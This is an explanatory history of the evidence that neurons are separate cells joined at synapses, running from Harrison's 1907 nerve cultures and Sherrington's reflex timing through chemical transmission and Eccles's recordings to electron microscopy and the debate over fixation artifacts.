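Held had used this possibility in 1906 to revise Hensen's theory, proposing that the fibre does grow out from its cell, but only inside bridges that other cells have already made. Harrison doubted that any stain could distinguish a fibre inside such a bridge from one wound around it. According to EBSCO, he remarked in 1910 that Held's version really refuted Hensen's.

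### Nerve fibres in a drop of lymph

Harrison's solution was to grow the fibres outside the body. *Observations on the Living Developing Nerve Fiber* (Harrison, 1907) describes how he took fragments of the future spinal cord from frog embryos before they contained any visible fibres. He put each fragment in a drop of fresh lymph from an adult frog, which clotted and held it still. He turned the cover slip over a hollow slide, sealed the edge with paraffin and watched the living tissue through the microscope. Some preparations lived for nearly four weeks, and by 1908 he had kept others alive for more than five.

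Harrison chose the clot because earlier attempts in salt solutions had failed and he suspected that a growing nerve needs something solid to grow along. The clot's fibrin threads could give the same mechanical support as Held's bridges, but they could not turn into nerve fibres.

After a day or more, fibres 1.5 to 3 micrometres thick extended from many of the fragments into the clot. Each had a swollen tip with fine filaments, and the tip changed shape so fast that he had difficulty drawing it. One fibre lengthened by almost 20 micrometres in 25 minutes, and another by more than 25 micrometres in 50 minutes. At these rates, about 0.8 and 0.5 micrometres a minute, even his longest fibre, which measured 0.2 millimetres, would have taken four to seven hours to grow. This may explain why he usually found fibres that had nearly finished growing.

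A movement of 20 micrometres is easily visible under a good light microscope, since it is about a hundred times the resolution limit of the best ones. Because the tissue was alive and unstained, Harrison also avoided the objections that anatomists had been raising against one another's stains. Fixation would have destroyed the evidence, since the fibres tore when he immersed them in preservative. To obtain permanent specimens, he replaced a piece of an embryo's spinal cord with a cylinder of clotted blood or lymph. A few days later, bare fibres had grown into it from the brain and the remaining cord.

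Harrison checked whether the threads were part of the clot, or whether any tissue would put out such threads in lymph, by testing muscle-forming tissue, yolk tissue, the notochord (the rod that supports the embryo's back) and skin from the belly. None of them produced such fibres. The tips of the threads also looked exactly like those of nerve fibres in sections of normal embryos of the same age.

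The cultures partly met Golgi's demand for proof that a fibre comes from a single cell. Most fibres emerged from a mass of tissue, so Harrison could not tell which cell had produced them. But in several cultures from the gill region, which supplies some of the nerve cells of the head, he saw fibres arise from individual cells. He also drew a single cell, still full of yolk, that had come loose from a piece of spinal cord and had a clear process moving at one end. These cases are few, but no other cell could have contributed to the loose cell's process.

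*The discovery of the growth cone and its influence on the study* quotes Harrison's distinction between two steps in nerve development. First the protoplasm extends into a filament, and then neurofibrils form inside it. Reduced silver staining depends on the fibrils, so it could miss the earliest part of an axon's growth, and only a living preparation could show that the protoplasm moves first.

### Fusion after growth

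By 1910, when Harrison published his full account, there was little reason to doubt that an axon grows from one cell and depends on that cell to survive. In his 1908 lecture, Harrison had claimed firm support only for the "embryological basis of the neurone concept". This limited claim fit his evidence, because his cultured fibres grew into an empty clot and he never saw one meet another neuron.

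An anatomist could accept these results and still believe in fusion, as Held did. He used Cajal's silver method on salamander and bird embryos and, according to Cajal, also found that axons are continuous with neuroblasts and that no chains of cells form them. But Held maintained that the endings later fuse with the cells they reach. Neither the regrown nerves nor the cultures could disprove this. The loss of endings after a nerve was cut was evidence against wide fusions, but anatomists might still have missed a few very thin threads between cells.

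Cajal had already conceded in Stockholm that a future stain might reveal such threads. In 1907 he added that even if anatomists had to give up the idea that neurons are separate, which he thought improbable, he would only have to erase "a couple of paragraphs from some books and 180 monographs".

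## Evidence from reflexes, transmitters and recordings inside cells

Threads too thin for any stain to show might still affect how signals travel. Physiologists could time an impulse through the spinal cord, send it backwards, and collect the chemicals that appeared when it arrived. In the 1950s they also recorded its effect from inside the receiving cell. They found that transmission between neurons differs from conduction along a nerve fibre, but they could not see the structure of the junction.

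### Sherrington's synapse

In the 1890s Charles Sherrington, professor of physiology at Liverpool, needed a name for the place where one nerve cell meets another while he was revising the spinal cord chapter of Michael Foster's physiology textbook. In the chapter, published in 1897, he wrote that, so far as anyone then knew, the tip of an axon branch is "not continuous with but merely in contact with" the next cell, and that this break might allow the impulse to change as it crosses.

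*The synapse: people, words and connections* traces the word "synapse" through Sherrington's letters. He first suggested "syndesm", from the Greek for a bond. Foster consulted a Cambridge classicist, Arthur Verrall, who proposed "synapse", from a verb meaning to touch together, so the name implied contact rather than fusion from the start. Edward Schäfer would have preferred "junction", but Sherrington objected that this implied a passive union. He wanted a word for an active catching hold, as when one wrestler grips another.

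### Timing a reflex

Sherrington argued for a special junction mainly by comparing reflexes with conduction along a nerve. In a 1906 book he listed about a dozen differences. The two most relevant to the neuron doctrine are that reflexes are slower and run in only one direction.

He worked on dogs whose spinal cord he had severed from the brain. When he stimulated the skin of a hind foot, the leg bent at the hip, knee and ankle. The time this should take, if the whole path behaved like a nerve, is easy to estimate. Sherrington put the path at two-thirds of a metre and the speed at 30 metres per second, and allowed 5 milliseconds for the muscle to start moving:

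0.667 / 30 ≈ 0.022 seconds, and 22 + 5 = 27 milliseconds.

Any time beyond this is delay in the spinal cord. The reflex usually took 60 to 120 milliseconds, which leaves 33 to 93 unexplained. With strong stimuli it took about 30, and once only 22, which is less than the estimate. The assumed speed must therefore be too low. Sherrington had taken it from frog nerve at 15 °C, and he knew that Hermann von Helmholtz had measured faster conduction in warm-blooded animals. Doubling the speed changes the results considerably:

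| Reflex time (ms) | Delay at 30 m/s (ms) | Delay at 60 m/s (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | −5 | 6 |
| 30 | 3 | 14 |
| 60 | 33 | 44 |
| 120 | 93 | 104 |

The size of the delay is therefore uncertain, but at either speed, a weak stimulus could add 90 milliseconds to the reflex compared with a strong one. There was no good evidence that weak stimuli travel more slowly along a nerve. Sherrington considered this difference stronger evidence than the slowness itself.

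A single synapse cannot account for most of the delay, since physiologists later found that a signal crosses a fast synapse in the spinal cord in less than a millisecond. Some reflexes pass through several neurons, and weak impulses need time to add up. In one experiment, Sherrington gave a dog 44 shocks, at 18 a second, before it began to scratch.

Sherrington also tested whether the delay came from preparing the junction. Several anatomists, including Cajal, had suggested that a nerve cell moves like an amoeba to make contact with the next. If so, a reflex already under way should respond much faster to a stronger stimulus, because the contact would already exist. In 30 trials, the first response took an average of 48 milliseconds and the added response to the stronger stimulus took 38. Sherrington thought the difference was too small to support the idea and concluded that the delay came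 from transmission itself.

He concluded by elimination that the delay probably arose at the meeting places between cells. It arose in the grey matter, which contains these meeting places as well as cell bodies, fine branches and glia. He ruled out glia because white matter contains them too. He ruled out cell bodies because some experimenters had found no delay where impulses pass the cell bodies of sensory neurons, though others had found one. He thought the fine branches unlikely because they are continuous with ordinary nerve fibres.

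The argument about fine branches is the weakest, because thin fibres conduct more slowly than thick ones. Golgi's network consisted of very thin threads in the grey matter, so he could have explained a delay there without any gap between cells.

### One-way conduction

One-way conduction is harder to reconcile with a network. A nerve fibre stimulated in the middle carries impulses towards both ends. But when an experimenter cuts a motor root and stimulates the end still attached to the spinal cord, the animal shows no reflex and no sign of sensation. The impulses travel backwards into the motor neurons and stop there. If those neurons were continuous with the sensory fibres, the impulses should spread into the sensory fibres too. Berlucchi (2007), in *Riflessioni sull'incontro mancato della neuroistologia di Golgi e Cajal con la neurofisiologia*, similarly argues that the fused axons in Golgi's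 theory would conduct in every direction, with countless short circuits.

Sherrington suggested that the synapse acts as a valve, perhaps because its membrane lets certain ions through in only one direction. He knew that in 1884 the physiologist Johannes Gad had proposed an alternative, that the dendrites of a motor neuron conduct only towards the axon, which would put the valve inside the cell. Evidence from reflexes alone could not show which explanation was right.

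Sherrington found support in jellyfish for linking one-way conduction to separate nerve cells. George Romanes had cut a jellyfish's bell into a long spiral strip and found that a contraction started at either end spread to the other. Bethe had described the nerve net of one jellyfish, *Rhizostoma*, as continuous from cell to cell, so two-way conduction seemed to go with fusion. But Bozler later found separate cells in living *Rhizostoma*. If he was right, a chain of separate cells can conduct both ways, so two-way conduction doesn't show that cells are fused. One-way conduction is still good evidence of a barrier somewhere.

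Sherrington was cautious about what the barrier was. He wrote that "if there be not actual confluence, there must be a surface of separation", and left it to histologists to say whether confluence occurs. He called such a surface likely in the vertebrate spinal cord, based partly on the histologists' stains and on degeneration after a cut, the same evidence the anatomists used. He also imagined a single membrane across the path, whereas a synapse has two membranes with a space between them.

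Burke (2007), in *Sir Charles Sherrington's the integrative action of the nervous system*, credits the 1906 book with settling the dispute in favour of the neuron doctrine for mammals. This overstates what Sherrington showed. His results gave physiologists a strong reason to treat neurons as separate, but a thin partition inside an otherwise continuous fibre would have explained those results equally well.

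### Why Golgi and Cajal made little use of physiology

Cajal had ample opportunity to use this work, but he seldom cited Sherrington. Sherrington helped to arrange Cajal's invitation to give the Croonian Lecture at the Royal Society in 1894, and put him up in London. De Carlos and Molnár (2019) report in *Cajal's Interactions with Sherrington and the Croonian Lecture* that this was their only meeting, and that Cajal's law of dynamic polarization inspired Sherrington. Thomson (2021) notes in *Circuits and Synapses* that neither Cajal nor Golgi mentioned the synapse in his Nobel lecture. Berlucchi found the word "synapse" only once in Cajal's long defence of the doctrine in 1933, and found no mention of Sherrington's contribution.

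Berlucchi thinks both men may have believed that the microscope could answer questions about function as well as structure. He adds that Cajal disliked sharing attention and trusted his own intuition about what a structure was for. The first explanation seems better, because Cajal had derived the direction of impulses from the shapes of cells and may not have felt he needed a physiologist to confirm it.

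Golgi was more openly distrustful. He regarded physiological interpretations as abstractions and a faithful drawing of a good preparation as a fact. In a May 1902 letter to the leading Italian physiologist Luigi Luciani, he called Cajal's baskets "a kind of anatomical gospel in the service of physiological interpretations".

Luciani at first accepted Golgi's view without much enthusiasm, but by 1923 he had turned against it. He argued that a diffuse network conflicts with the fact that people feel touches at different points on the skin as separate sensations. Golgi's loosely bounded territories might explain how a person tells a hand from a foot, but hardly how they tell apart two points on the same finger. Luciani also complained that histologists ignored what physiologists had found independently.

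In a passage that DeFelipe quotes, Cajal compared the way impulses cross between neurons to electric current passing through a splice between two wires. The comparison explains how a signal could pass between cells that are not fused. But a splice conducts equally well in both directions and adds no noticeable delay, so the comparison doesn't explain the one-way conduction and the delay that had led Sherrington to the idea of the synapse.

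### Loewi's frog hearts

Most physiologists also assumed that signals crossed from one cell to the next electrically. *Reductionistic Explanations of Cognitive Information Processing* attributes this to a long tradition of studying nerves as electrical systems, and adds that the first researchers with evidence for a chemical step did not press their claims. In 1904 Thomas Elliott, a student at Cambridge, suggested that nerves might release adrenaline at their endings, but few people took notice. Walter Dixon then looked for a substance released by a stimulated heart that would affect another heart. According to *Minding the gap*, the Austrian pharmacologist Otto Loewi's 1921 experiment followed much the same plan.

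Loewi used the vagus, a nerve that slows the heart. *Otto Loewi*, an encyclopedia biography, describes the steps:

1. He isolated the hearts of two frogs and filled one with Ringer's solution, a salt solution that keeps tissue alive.
2. He stimulated the vagus nerve of that heart, which slowed down.
3. He moved some of the fluid into the second heart, whose vagus he had not stimulated.
4. The second heart slowed down at once.

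Only the fluid had passed between the hearts, so it must have carried a substance that slows the beat. Some laboratories got contrary results, but others had confirmed the effect by 1927. The substance proved to be acetylcholine.

Loewi had shown that a nerve can influence another cell without a thread joining them, but not that such threads are absent, since a fibre fused with its target might release a chemical too. His experiments also used heart muscle, which beats by itself and which the vagus only slows, whereas a synapse between neurons has to pass on single impulses within milliseconds.

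### Soup and sparks

Henry Dale, a British pharmacologist, and his colleagues extended the idea of chemical transmission to faster junctions. In his Nobel lecture, *Some Recent Extensions of the Chemical Transmission of the Effects of Nerve*, Dale (1936) admitted that when each arriving impulse produced a single outgoing impulse, it looked like "a direct, unbroken conduction". A chemical could account for this only if it appeared almost instantly and vanished within a few milliseconds.

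His colleagues Wilhelm Feldberg and John Gaddum tested this in a ganglion in a cat's neck. A ganglion is a cluster of nerve cells outside the brain and spinal cord, where signals pass from one neuron to another. They ran fluid through the ganglion's blood vessels and added eserine, a drug that blocks the enzyme that destroys acetylcholine. When they stimulated the incoming fibres, acetylcholine appeared in the outflow. Feldberg and Marthe Vogt later found the same in muscle, where each impulse released an estimated three million molecules at each nerve ending.

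Two further experiments indicated that the endings of the incoming fibres released the acetylcholine. A ganglion contained almost none after these fibres had degenerated. When Feldberg and Vartiainen paralysed the ganglion cells with curarine, the cells stopped responding but acetylcholine output did not fall. The second result also counts against simple continuity, because the drug stopped the signal while impulses were still reaching the endings. A defender of continuity would have had to say that the drug blocked conduction just beyond the endings.

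Many physiologists, especially those trained by Sherrington, resisted the idea of chemical transmission. Their leader was the Australian John Eccles, who had worked with Sherrington at Oxford. Eccles thought the current of an arriving impulse directly excited the next cell. The argument became known as "soup" against "sparks". Both sides assumed separate cells and disagreed about what crossed between them, so the argument did not revive the reticular theory.

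Eccles's best argument for electrical transmission was the speed of the response. He also found that eserine did not prolong the fast part of a ganglion's response, although it should have if acetylcholine caused that part. But Dale had warned that eserine also paralyses ganglion cells, so the result is hard to interpret. The prediction held in muscle, where, with eserine, a single volley of nerve impulses produced a burst of contractions instead of one twitch.

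Eccles's evidence from the spinal cord was weaker still. According to Thomson, Eccles applied acetylcholine and an enzyme blocker to a frog's spinal cord, saw no effect, and took this to support electrical transmission. At most, the result was evidence against acetylcholine as the transmitter, and physiologists then knew of hardly any others they could test.

### Recording inside motor neurons

In May 1945 Eccles met the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should state hypotheses precisely enough for an experiment to refute them. Curtis and Andersen describe Popper's effect on Eccles in *John Carew Eccles 1903-1997*. Eccles published an exact version of his electrical theory that year, and in 1947 he and Chandler Brooks added one for inhibition, in which one neuron makes another less likely to fire. They proposed that a small cell with a short axon, without firing itself, sends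 weak currents through the surface of the motor neuron.

Testing this properly required an electrode inside the motor neuron. In June 1951, in Dunedin, New Zealand, Eccles, Lawrence Brock and John Coombs recorded from inside these cells in cats, using a glass tube filled with salt solution, with a tip about 0.5 micrometres wide. Eccles gave typical readings in his Nobel lecture, *The ionic mechanism of postsynaptic inhibition* (1963). At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Excitatory fibres make it less negative, and their effects add up. In his example cell, an impulse began once the change reached 18 millivolts.

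On 20 August 1951 they recorded inhibition. The electrical theory predicted that the inside of the cell would become less negative, but it became more negative. Eccles immediately gave up the theory and accepted that both inhibition and excitation in the spinal cord are chemical, a change of mind that Dale compared to Saul's conversion on the road to Damascus.

Strictly, the result refuted only the theory of inhibition. The case for chemical excitation depended more on later recordings, in which Eccles's group changed the voltage of the receiving cell with a steady current. The excitatory response changed size roughly in proportion and finally reversed. One would expect this if a transmitter opens the membrane to ions, because the current through it is then

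I = g × (V − E),

where g is the conductance of the opened membrane (how easily ions pass), V is the cell's voltage and E is the voltage at which the current reverses. For inhibition E is about −80 millivolts. At a resting voltage of −70, V − E is +10, so positive current flows out and the inside becomes more negative.

The group also changed E by injecting chloride into a cell. This more than tripled the chloride concentration inside, and the inhibitory response became excitatory. If chloride alone carried the current, tripling its concentration should raise E by about 61.5 × log₁₀ 3 ≈ 29 millivolts at body temperature, to well above the resting voltage. Larger injections of sulphate had no such effect. The response therefore depended on which ions the receiving cell's own membrane let through.

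The inhibitory responses Eccles recorded are the strongest physiological evidence against transmission through fused fibres. An impulse makes the inside of a fibre more positive, so it could hardly make the next cell more negative by flowing straight into it. The small excitatory responses alone would not exclude fusion, because a thin bridge between two cells could weaken and delay an impulse. The argument from inhibition covers only the synapses Eccles recorded from and does not show that neurons never join elsewhere. Physiologists later found synapses that work electrically.

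Eccles also had a reason to expect a space between the cells. The current that enters a cell beneath an excitatory ending has to come from the fluid outside, so it must flow between the two membranes, and a very narrow gap would impede it. His electrode's tip was about 25 times as wide as the synaptic cleft, so he could not use it to measure the gap. When he made this argument in 1963, he took the width from electron micrographs.

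## Electron microscopy of the synapse and its own preparation artifacts

Microscopists had only recently measured the width of the synaptic cleft that Eccles relied on in 1963. They needed an electron beam, which has a far shorter wavelength than light, and slices of brain thin and dry enough for the beam to pass through. They prepared those slices with chemicals at least as harsh as Golgi's, so they faced the same suspicion that the method had produced what they saw.

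### Why electrons can resolve the gap

An electron behaves like a wave, and the faster it moves, the shorter its wavelength. If a voltage V accelerates it, the wavelength is approximately

λ = 1.23 / √V nanometres,

or 0.0043 nanometres at 80,000 volts. Green light has a wavelength more than 100,000 times as long. Microscopists cannot use all of this advantage, because magnetic lenses badly blur electrons that travel far from the centre of the lens. They therefore restrict the beam to a narrow cone, with a numerical aperture of about 0.01. By the formula for the light microscope, the smallest separation they can see is then

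d = 0.0043 / (2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.2 nanometres,

about a hundredth of the width of the cleft. The review *Mapping mammalian synaptic connectivity* gives 0.05 nanometres, which only the best modern instruments reach. In stained tissue the practical limit is nearer one or two nanometres, because the grains of metal and the thickness of the slice blur the picture, but that is still ample.

The German physicist Ernst Ruska developed the electron microscope in 1931, but researchers took another twenty years to learn how to prepare brain tissue for it. The electron beam has to travel through a vacuum, so the specimen must be dry. It must also be very thin, because electrons can pass through only a fraction of a micrometre of it. In 1948, the American anatomist Sanford Palay had to study chromosomes at the Rockefeller Institute from plastic replicas because nobody could yet cut suitable sections.

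By 1952 this had changed. Peters, Rosenbluth and colleagues (2004), in *Sanford Louis Palay*, quote Palay's list of the advances. George Palade had fixed tissue in osmium tetroxide, with a buffer to keep the acidity steady. Osmium binds to the fats in cell membranes and holds them in place. Its heavy atoms also scatter electrons, so the membranes look dark. Borysko, Swerdlow and colleagues embedded the fixed tissue in butyl methacrylate, a liquid that hardens into a plastic firm enough to slice. Harrison Latta made knives for the slicing by breaking plate glass.

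Sections had to be thin for a geometrical reason as well. Suppose the cleft has width w, the section has thickness t, and the cleft leans away from the beam by an angle θ. A micrograph flattens the whole thickness of the section into one plane, so a clear strip remains between the two membranes only if

sin θ < w / t.

A cleft 20 nanometres wide in a section 100 nanometres thick can tilt no more than about 12 degrees from upright before its membranes overlap in the image and look like a single band. In a 50-nanometre section, the limit is about 24 degrees. An electron micrograph can therefore show false fusions, much as a black-reaction slide can where two fibres cross, so the microscopist has to search for contacts that happen to stand upright in the section.

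Thin sections also lose the view of whole cells that Golgi's stain had provided. A cell body 20 micrometres across spans 400 sections, each 50 nanometres thick, and in any one of them its branches appear as scattered outlines among thousands of others. Peters and colleagues count matching these outlines to cells among the field's earliest challenges. Palay became very fond of the Golgi method because its pictures of whole cells helped him interpret his micrographs.

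### The first pictures of synapses

For *Ultrastructure of Two Invertebrate Synapses*, Robertson (1953) chose animals with nerve fibres so large that he could find the junction with a light microscope before cutting thin sections of it. He examined the junction between giant fibres in the crayfish nerve cord and a giant motor fibre, and a junction between two giant fibres in the squid's stellate ganglion. He perfused the ganglia with formalin, osmium tetroxide or both, cut sections about 100 nanometres thick, dissolved the embedding plastic and shadowed the tissue lightly with chromium.

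He found that the receiving fibre in the crayfish sends out short processes, which push through the sheaths of both fibres and lie against the transmitting fibre. A membrane seemed to surround each process completely. He estimated that each membrane was 30 nanometres thick and that 60 nanometres separated the contents of the two fibres. In many places the two membranes appeared to merge into one of double thickness. Elsewhere an empty space up to several tens of nanometres wide lay between them.

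In one of the first papers to describe a synaptic gap, Robertson thought the space was probably a result of fixation and preparation. He wrote that it was impossible to state "with any degree of certainty" whether it existed in the living synapse.

But his measurements allow for a real gap. A cell membrane is now known to be less than 10 nanometres thick, so two membranes and a 20-nanometre cleft would fit within the 60 nanometres he measured. He may have counted part of the space as membrane. The crayfish synapse was also an unlucky choice. Physiologists found later in the 1950s that current passes directly between its cells, so the very close contact he saw may have been real.

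Robertson's evidence against continuity between nerve cells did not depend on the gap. Earlier authors had speculated that axoplasm, the contents of the axon, or neurofibrils might continue from one cell into the next, but he saw a membrane separating the cells. He also found that filaments were much more densely packed on the receiving side than on the transmitting side. If fibrils ran through the junction, as Apáthy had described in leeches, one would expect similar numbers on both sides.

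Palay obtained his first good pictures of a mammalian synapse in August 1953, from the abducens nucleus of the rat, a group of motor neurons in the brainstem that help to move the eye. He had fixed the cells by injecting osmium tetroxide into the fourth ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity close to them. On the surfaces of cell bodies and dendrites he saw club-shaped endings full of mitochondria and small round vesicles. The vesicles clustered against the membrane facing the next cell, where the membranes of both cells were thicker and darker and about 20 nanometres apart. His friend George Pappas had shown him similar vesicles in an amoeba earlier that summer.

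Palay later called himself "the first one to see the synaptic junction". This can be true only for mammals, because Robertson had submitted his micrographs in January. Palay and Palade presented the vesicles at a meeting in 1954 and described the fine structure of neurons in 1955. Palay published a fuller account of the synapses in 1956. Peters and colleagues write that the space between the membranes directly confirmed what Cajal had inferred.

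Also in 1954, Eduardo De Robertis and Stanley Bennett reported vesicles in nerve endings from a frog's sympathetic ganglia and an earthworm's nerve cord. Apáthy had claimed that fibrils pass between the earthworm's nerve cells. Vesicles in some endings do not rule out fusions elsewhere in the animal, but they suggest that those endings release a chemical. The vesicles lie on one side of a double membrane, which would be strange in the middle of a continuous conductor but makes sense if a chemical crosses the membrane in one direction.

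These studies covered the brainstem, ganglia and invertebrates. The synapses of the cerebral cortex were still unknown, partly because reduced silver stained virtually none of them. The cortex lies at the surface of the brain, so even fixatives that penetrate poorly can reach it quickly. Gray (1959) took advantage of this in *Axo-somatic and axo-dendritic synapses of the cerebral cortex*, treating the tissue with osmium tetroxide and then with phosphotungstic acid, which brought out the dense material at the junctions.

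Gray distinguished two types of synapse. In type 1, the dense layer under the receiving membrane is thicker than the one on the transmitting side, and the cleft is relatively wide and contains dense material. He found these synapses on dendritic spines. In type 2, the two layers are about equally thick and the cleft is narrower. These synapses lie on cell bodies and dendrite stems. Anatomists later found that type 1 is usually excitatory and type 2 usually inhibitory.

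He also noticed that at the edges of his blocks, where cutting had torn the cells open, the dense layer of the receiving cell often remained attached to the ending, although the rest of that cell had gone. The two membranes evidently stick together firmly across the cleft, so some kind of adhesive seems likely, although it need not be the cement that Cajal had imagined.

### Could shrinkage have opened the gap?

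Very little shrinkage would be enough to separate two touching cells. If each is 1 micrometre across and shrinks towards its own centre by 2 per cent, both surfaces draw back by 10 nanometres, leaving a gap of 20 nanometres. Fixing and drying can easily shrink tissue by more than 2 per cent, so Robertson's suspicion was reasonable.

But if shrinkage caused the gap, its width should depend on the size of the cells. The surface of a cell body 20 micrometres across would draw back by 200 nanometres, so endings on cell bodies should have far wider clefts than endings on tiny spines. Palay's endings on cell bodies had clefts of only about 20 nanometres, and in the cortex Gray examined, the wider clefts were on the spines, the reverse of what simple shrinkage would produce. Tissue under tension should also tear where it is most weakly attached, and synapses are among the strongest attachments.

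The neuron doctrine also does not depend on the gap, because two cells with complete membranes are separate even if the membranes touch. Shrinkage might pull two surfaces apart, but it would not give each of them a membrane and a dense layer, or produce a cluster of vesicles on only one side. If the cleft had turned out to be an artifact, anatomists would have had to revise their account of how signals cross between neurons, but not Waldeyer's claim that neurons are separate cells.

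A sceptic could still ask whether the membranes were real. Bacteriologists later learned that chemical fixation can create mesosomes, convincing membrane structures that living bacteria do not have. Taking more pictures of neurons fixed in the same way could not rule out a similar artifact.

According to Peters and colleagues, Palay had "a strong intuition regarding what was true structure and what was artifact". He counted splits in myelin, swollen astrocytes (a type of glial cell) and large spaces between brain cells as artifacts. To avoid them, he and his colleagues developed a method, published in 1962, of perfusing the brain with osmium tetroxide through the blood vessels. He insisted on giving the animal artificial respiration beforehand.

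The results looked much better than those from tissue dropped into fixative. But Palay judged a method partly by whether it removed features he already considered false, which was risky. He accepted a narrow space at the synapse as real and rejected wide spaces elsewhere in the same micrographs as artifacts, and he could not test either judgement properly with another chemical fixative. He was right about the synapse and the swollen astrocytes but wrong about much of the space elsewhere.

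### Van Harreveld's frozen cerebellum

Physiologists had reason to doubt the tightly packed tissue in micrographs of chemically fixed brain, which showed much less space between cells than their measurements indicated. In 1955 ion measurements put the extracellular space, the fluid-filled space outside cells, at about a fifth of the brain's volume. Measurements of electrical resistance and of how molecules spread through living tissue gave similar figures, and the review *Brain Extracellular Space* (2017) still gives about 20 per cent.

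Anton Van Harreveld, a physiologist at the California Institute of Technology, suspected that the space disappears before the fixative has done its work. Van Harreveld, Crowell and Malhotra (1965), in *A Study of Extracellular Space in Central Nervous Tissue by Freeze-Substitution*, describe how they avoided this in the cerebellum of white mice:

1. They pressed the exposed surface of the cerebellum against a polished silver mirror at about −207 °C.
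2. They left the frozen tissue for two days at −85 °C in acetone containing 2 per cent osmium tetroxide. The acetone slowly replaced the ice while the osmium fixed the tissue.
3. They embedded it in plastic, cut sections and stained them with lead or uranium salts.

They froze some animals within 30 seconds of stopping the circulation and others after eight minutes without oxygen. The first group had plenty of space between the fine axons of the molecular layer. In the second group, this space had closed completely or shrunk to narrow slits.

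Both groups went through the same freezing, acetone and osmium, so the difference between them must have come from changes in the tissue during the eight minutes. Cells deprived of oxygen can no longer keep ions on the proper side of their membranes, and water follows the ions into the cells. Perfusing an animal with fixative also cuts off its normal blood supply, so this swelling probably begins in chemically fixed brains before the fixative has reached every cell.

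In the quickly frozen tissue, Van Harreveld and colleagues found that the synaptic cleft had its "usual width", 25 to 30 nanometres. This is the most direct answer to Robertson's doubt, because the tissue had frozen before formalin or osmium could act on it, and the cleft had not widened along with the spaces between axons. The figure is a little above Palay's 20 nanometres, which ordinary shrinkage or a different choice of where each membrane ends could explain. Van Harreveld's group evidently did not regard the difference as a discrepancy.

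Frozen tissue still passed through acetone and osmium, which might have caused artifacts of their own. In *Demonstration of Extracellular Space by Freeze-Drying in the Cerebellar Molecular Layer*, Van Harreveld and Malhotra dried the frozen cerebellum at −79 °C instead of using an acetone bath. They again saw appreciable space between the axons when they froze the tissue within 30 seconds, and none when they froze it after eight minutes. Near the synapses, however, glial cells lay against the endings and dendrites with no visible gap, even in the quickly frozen tissue. Two cells can therefore remain distinct with no space between them, which is another reason not to treat the gap as the test of separateness.

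Another objection is that freezing works well only near the surface, where the tissue might not be typical of the brain. In *The Magnitude of the Extracellular Space in Electron Micrographs*, van Harreveld and Steiner examined brains perfused with glutaraldehyde, a fixative that had come into use in the 1960s, and found more extracellular space near the surface than deeper in the brain. They suggested that the surface tissue took up cerebrospinal fluid during the perfusion. This makes superficial samples of chemically fixed brain unreliable. Fluid uptake is less of a worry in tissue that freezes almost at once, because the fluid has little time to move.

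The choice of fixative and the timing also matter. After two minutes of perfusion with another aldehyde, hydroxyadipaldehyde, the cortex had swollen dendrites and hardly any space between cells. After 15 to 20 minutes, the space was abundant again. An anatomist who saw only one of these stages could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the living brain.

### Mouse cortex prepared both ways

Korogod, Petersen and Knott repeated the comparison with better equipment in *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation* (2015). They fixed some mice by the standard method of pumping glutaraldehyde and paraformaldehyde through the heart. They cut a small piece of cortex from each of the others and froze it within 90 seconds of decapitation, using high pressure to hinder the growth of ice crystals. They then replaced the ice with solvent at low temperature,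 much as Van Harreveld had done.

To measure shrinkage they used the barrels in the touch area of the cortex as landmarks. Compared with fresh tissue, chemical fixation made the cortex 16 per cent thinner and shortened it by 18 per cent from front to back, but did not change its width. Together these give

0.84 × 0.82 × 1.00 ≈ 0.69,

a loss of about 30 per cent of the volume. At a finer scale the two preparations differed as follows.

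| Measurement | Chemically fixed | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Extracellular space, share of volume | 2.5% | 15.4% |
| Astrocytes, share of volume | 14.4% | 7.4% |
| Axons and dendrites, share of volume | 84.1% | 76.7% |
| Synapses per cubic micrometre | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Distance from edge of a spine synapse to nearest membrane | 53 nm | 166 nm |
| Spine synapses at least partly wrapped by an astrocyte | 62% | 34% |

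The shares alone don't show how the volume of the axons and dendrites changed, because the total volume shrank too. If the frozen tissue kept its natural volume, axons and dendrites took up 76.7 of every 100 units before fixation and about 59 (0.70 × 84.1) after it, a loss of nearly a quarter. By the same calculation, the extracellular space fell from 15.4 units to 1.7, while the astrocytes grew from 7.4 to about 10.

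These figures also undermine the idea that shrinkage opened the cleft. A loss of a quarter in volume means the axons and dendrites became about 8 per cent narrower, four times the shrinkage needed to open a 20-nanometre gap in the example above. Yet the spaces around them closed, as the whole tissue contracted and the astrocytes swelled into the remaining space. Chemical fixation of the brain is therefore more likely to hide a gap than to create one.

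Korogod and colleagues could see synapses clearly in both frozen and chemically fixed tissue. They did not report the width of the cleft, but they counted vesicles only at synapses cut at right angles to it, so the cleft was visible in both. But within 30 nanometres of the transmitting membrane, the frozen synapses had 10.5 vesicles per micrometre of membrane, compared with 3.0 after chemical fixation.

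The distinction between Gray's two types of synapse also disappeared in the frozen cortex, where the dense layers looked similarly symmetrical at all synapses and all the vesicles were round. After chemical fixation, type 2 synapses had flattened vesicles, on average 41 nanometres long and 28 wide. Korogod and colleagues then fixed some tissue chemically before freezing it, and both types reappeared. The differences therefore came from the chemical fixation, not the later embedding.

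Gray's classification still has value. Inhibitory and excitatory endings react differently to the same fixative, so there must be some real difference between them, perhaps in what the vesicles contain. Anatomists had used flattened vesicles to recognise inhibitory synapses for decades with reasonable success, even though the vesicles are not flat in the living brain.

Korogod and colleagues also checked whether freezing creates extracellular space. They froze some slices of living brain and dipped others in chemical fixative, and found similar amounts of space in both near the surface. Deeper than about 10 micrometres, ice had damaged the frozen slices. They measured 15.4 per cent extracellular space in the frozen cortex, somewhat below the 18 to 22 per cent that physiologists measured in the adult rat. Some space may have closed during the 90 seconds before freezing, though the two species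 may also differ.

### Synapses without stain or plastic

Cryo-electron tomography omits the osmium that Van Harreveld and Korogod's group both used to make membranes visible. The microscopist freezes a very thin specimen so fast that its water turns to glass, keeps it frozen in the microscope and photographs it from many angles. A computer combines the pictures into a three-dimensional image. The contrast comes from the tissue itself, so no metal deposit can be mistaken for a membrane.

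Korogod and colleagues cite tomography by Fernández-Busnadiego and colleagues (2010) of synaptosomes, nerve endings that break off and seal when brain tissue is ground up. Many keep a piece of the receiving membrane, because the junction holds while the cells around it tear. At rest, the vesicles in these endings were most concentrated next to the transmitting membrane, as in the frozen cortex, a pattern that chemical fixation had obscured. After stimulation, they were scarcest there.

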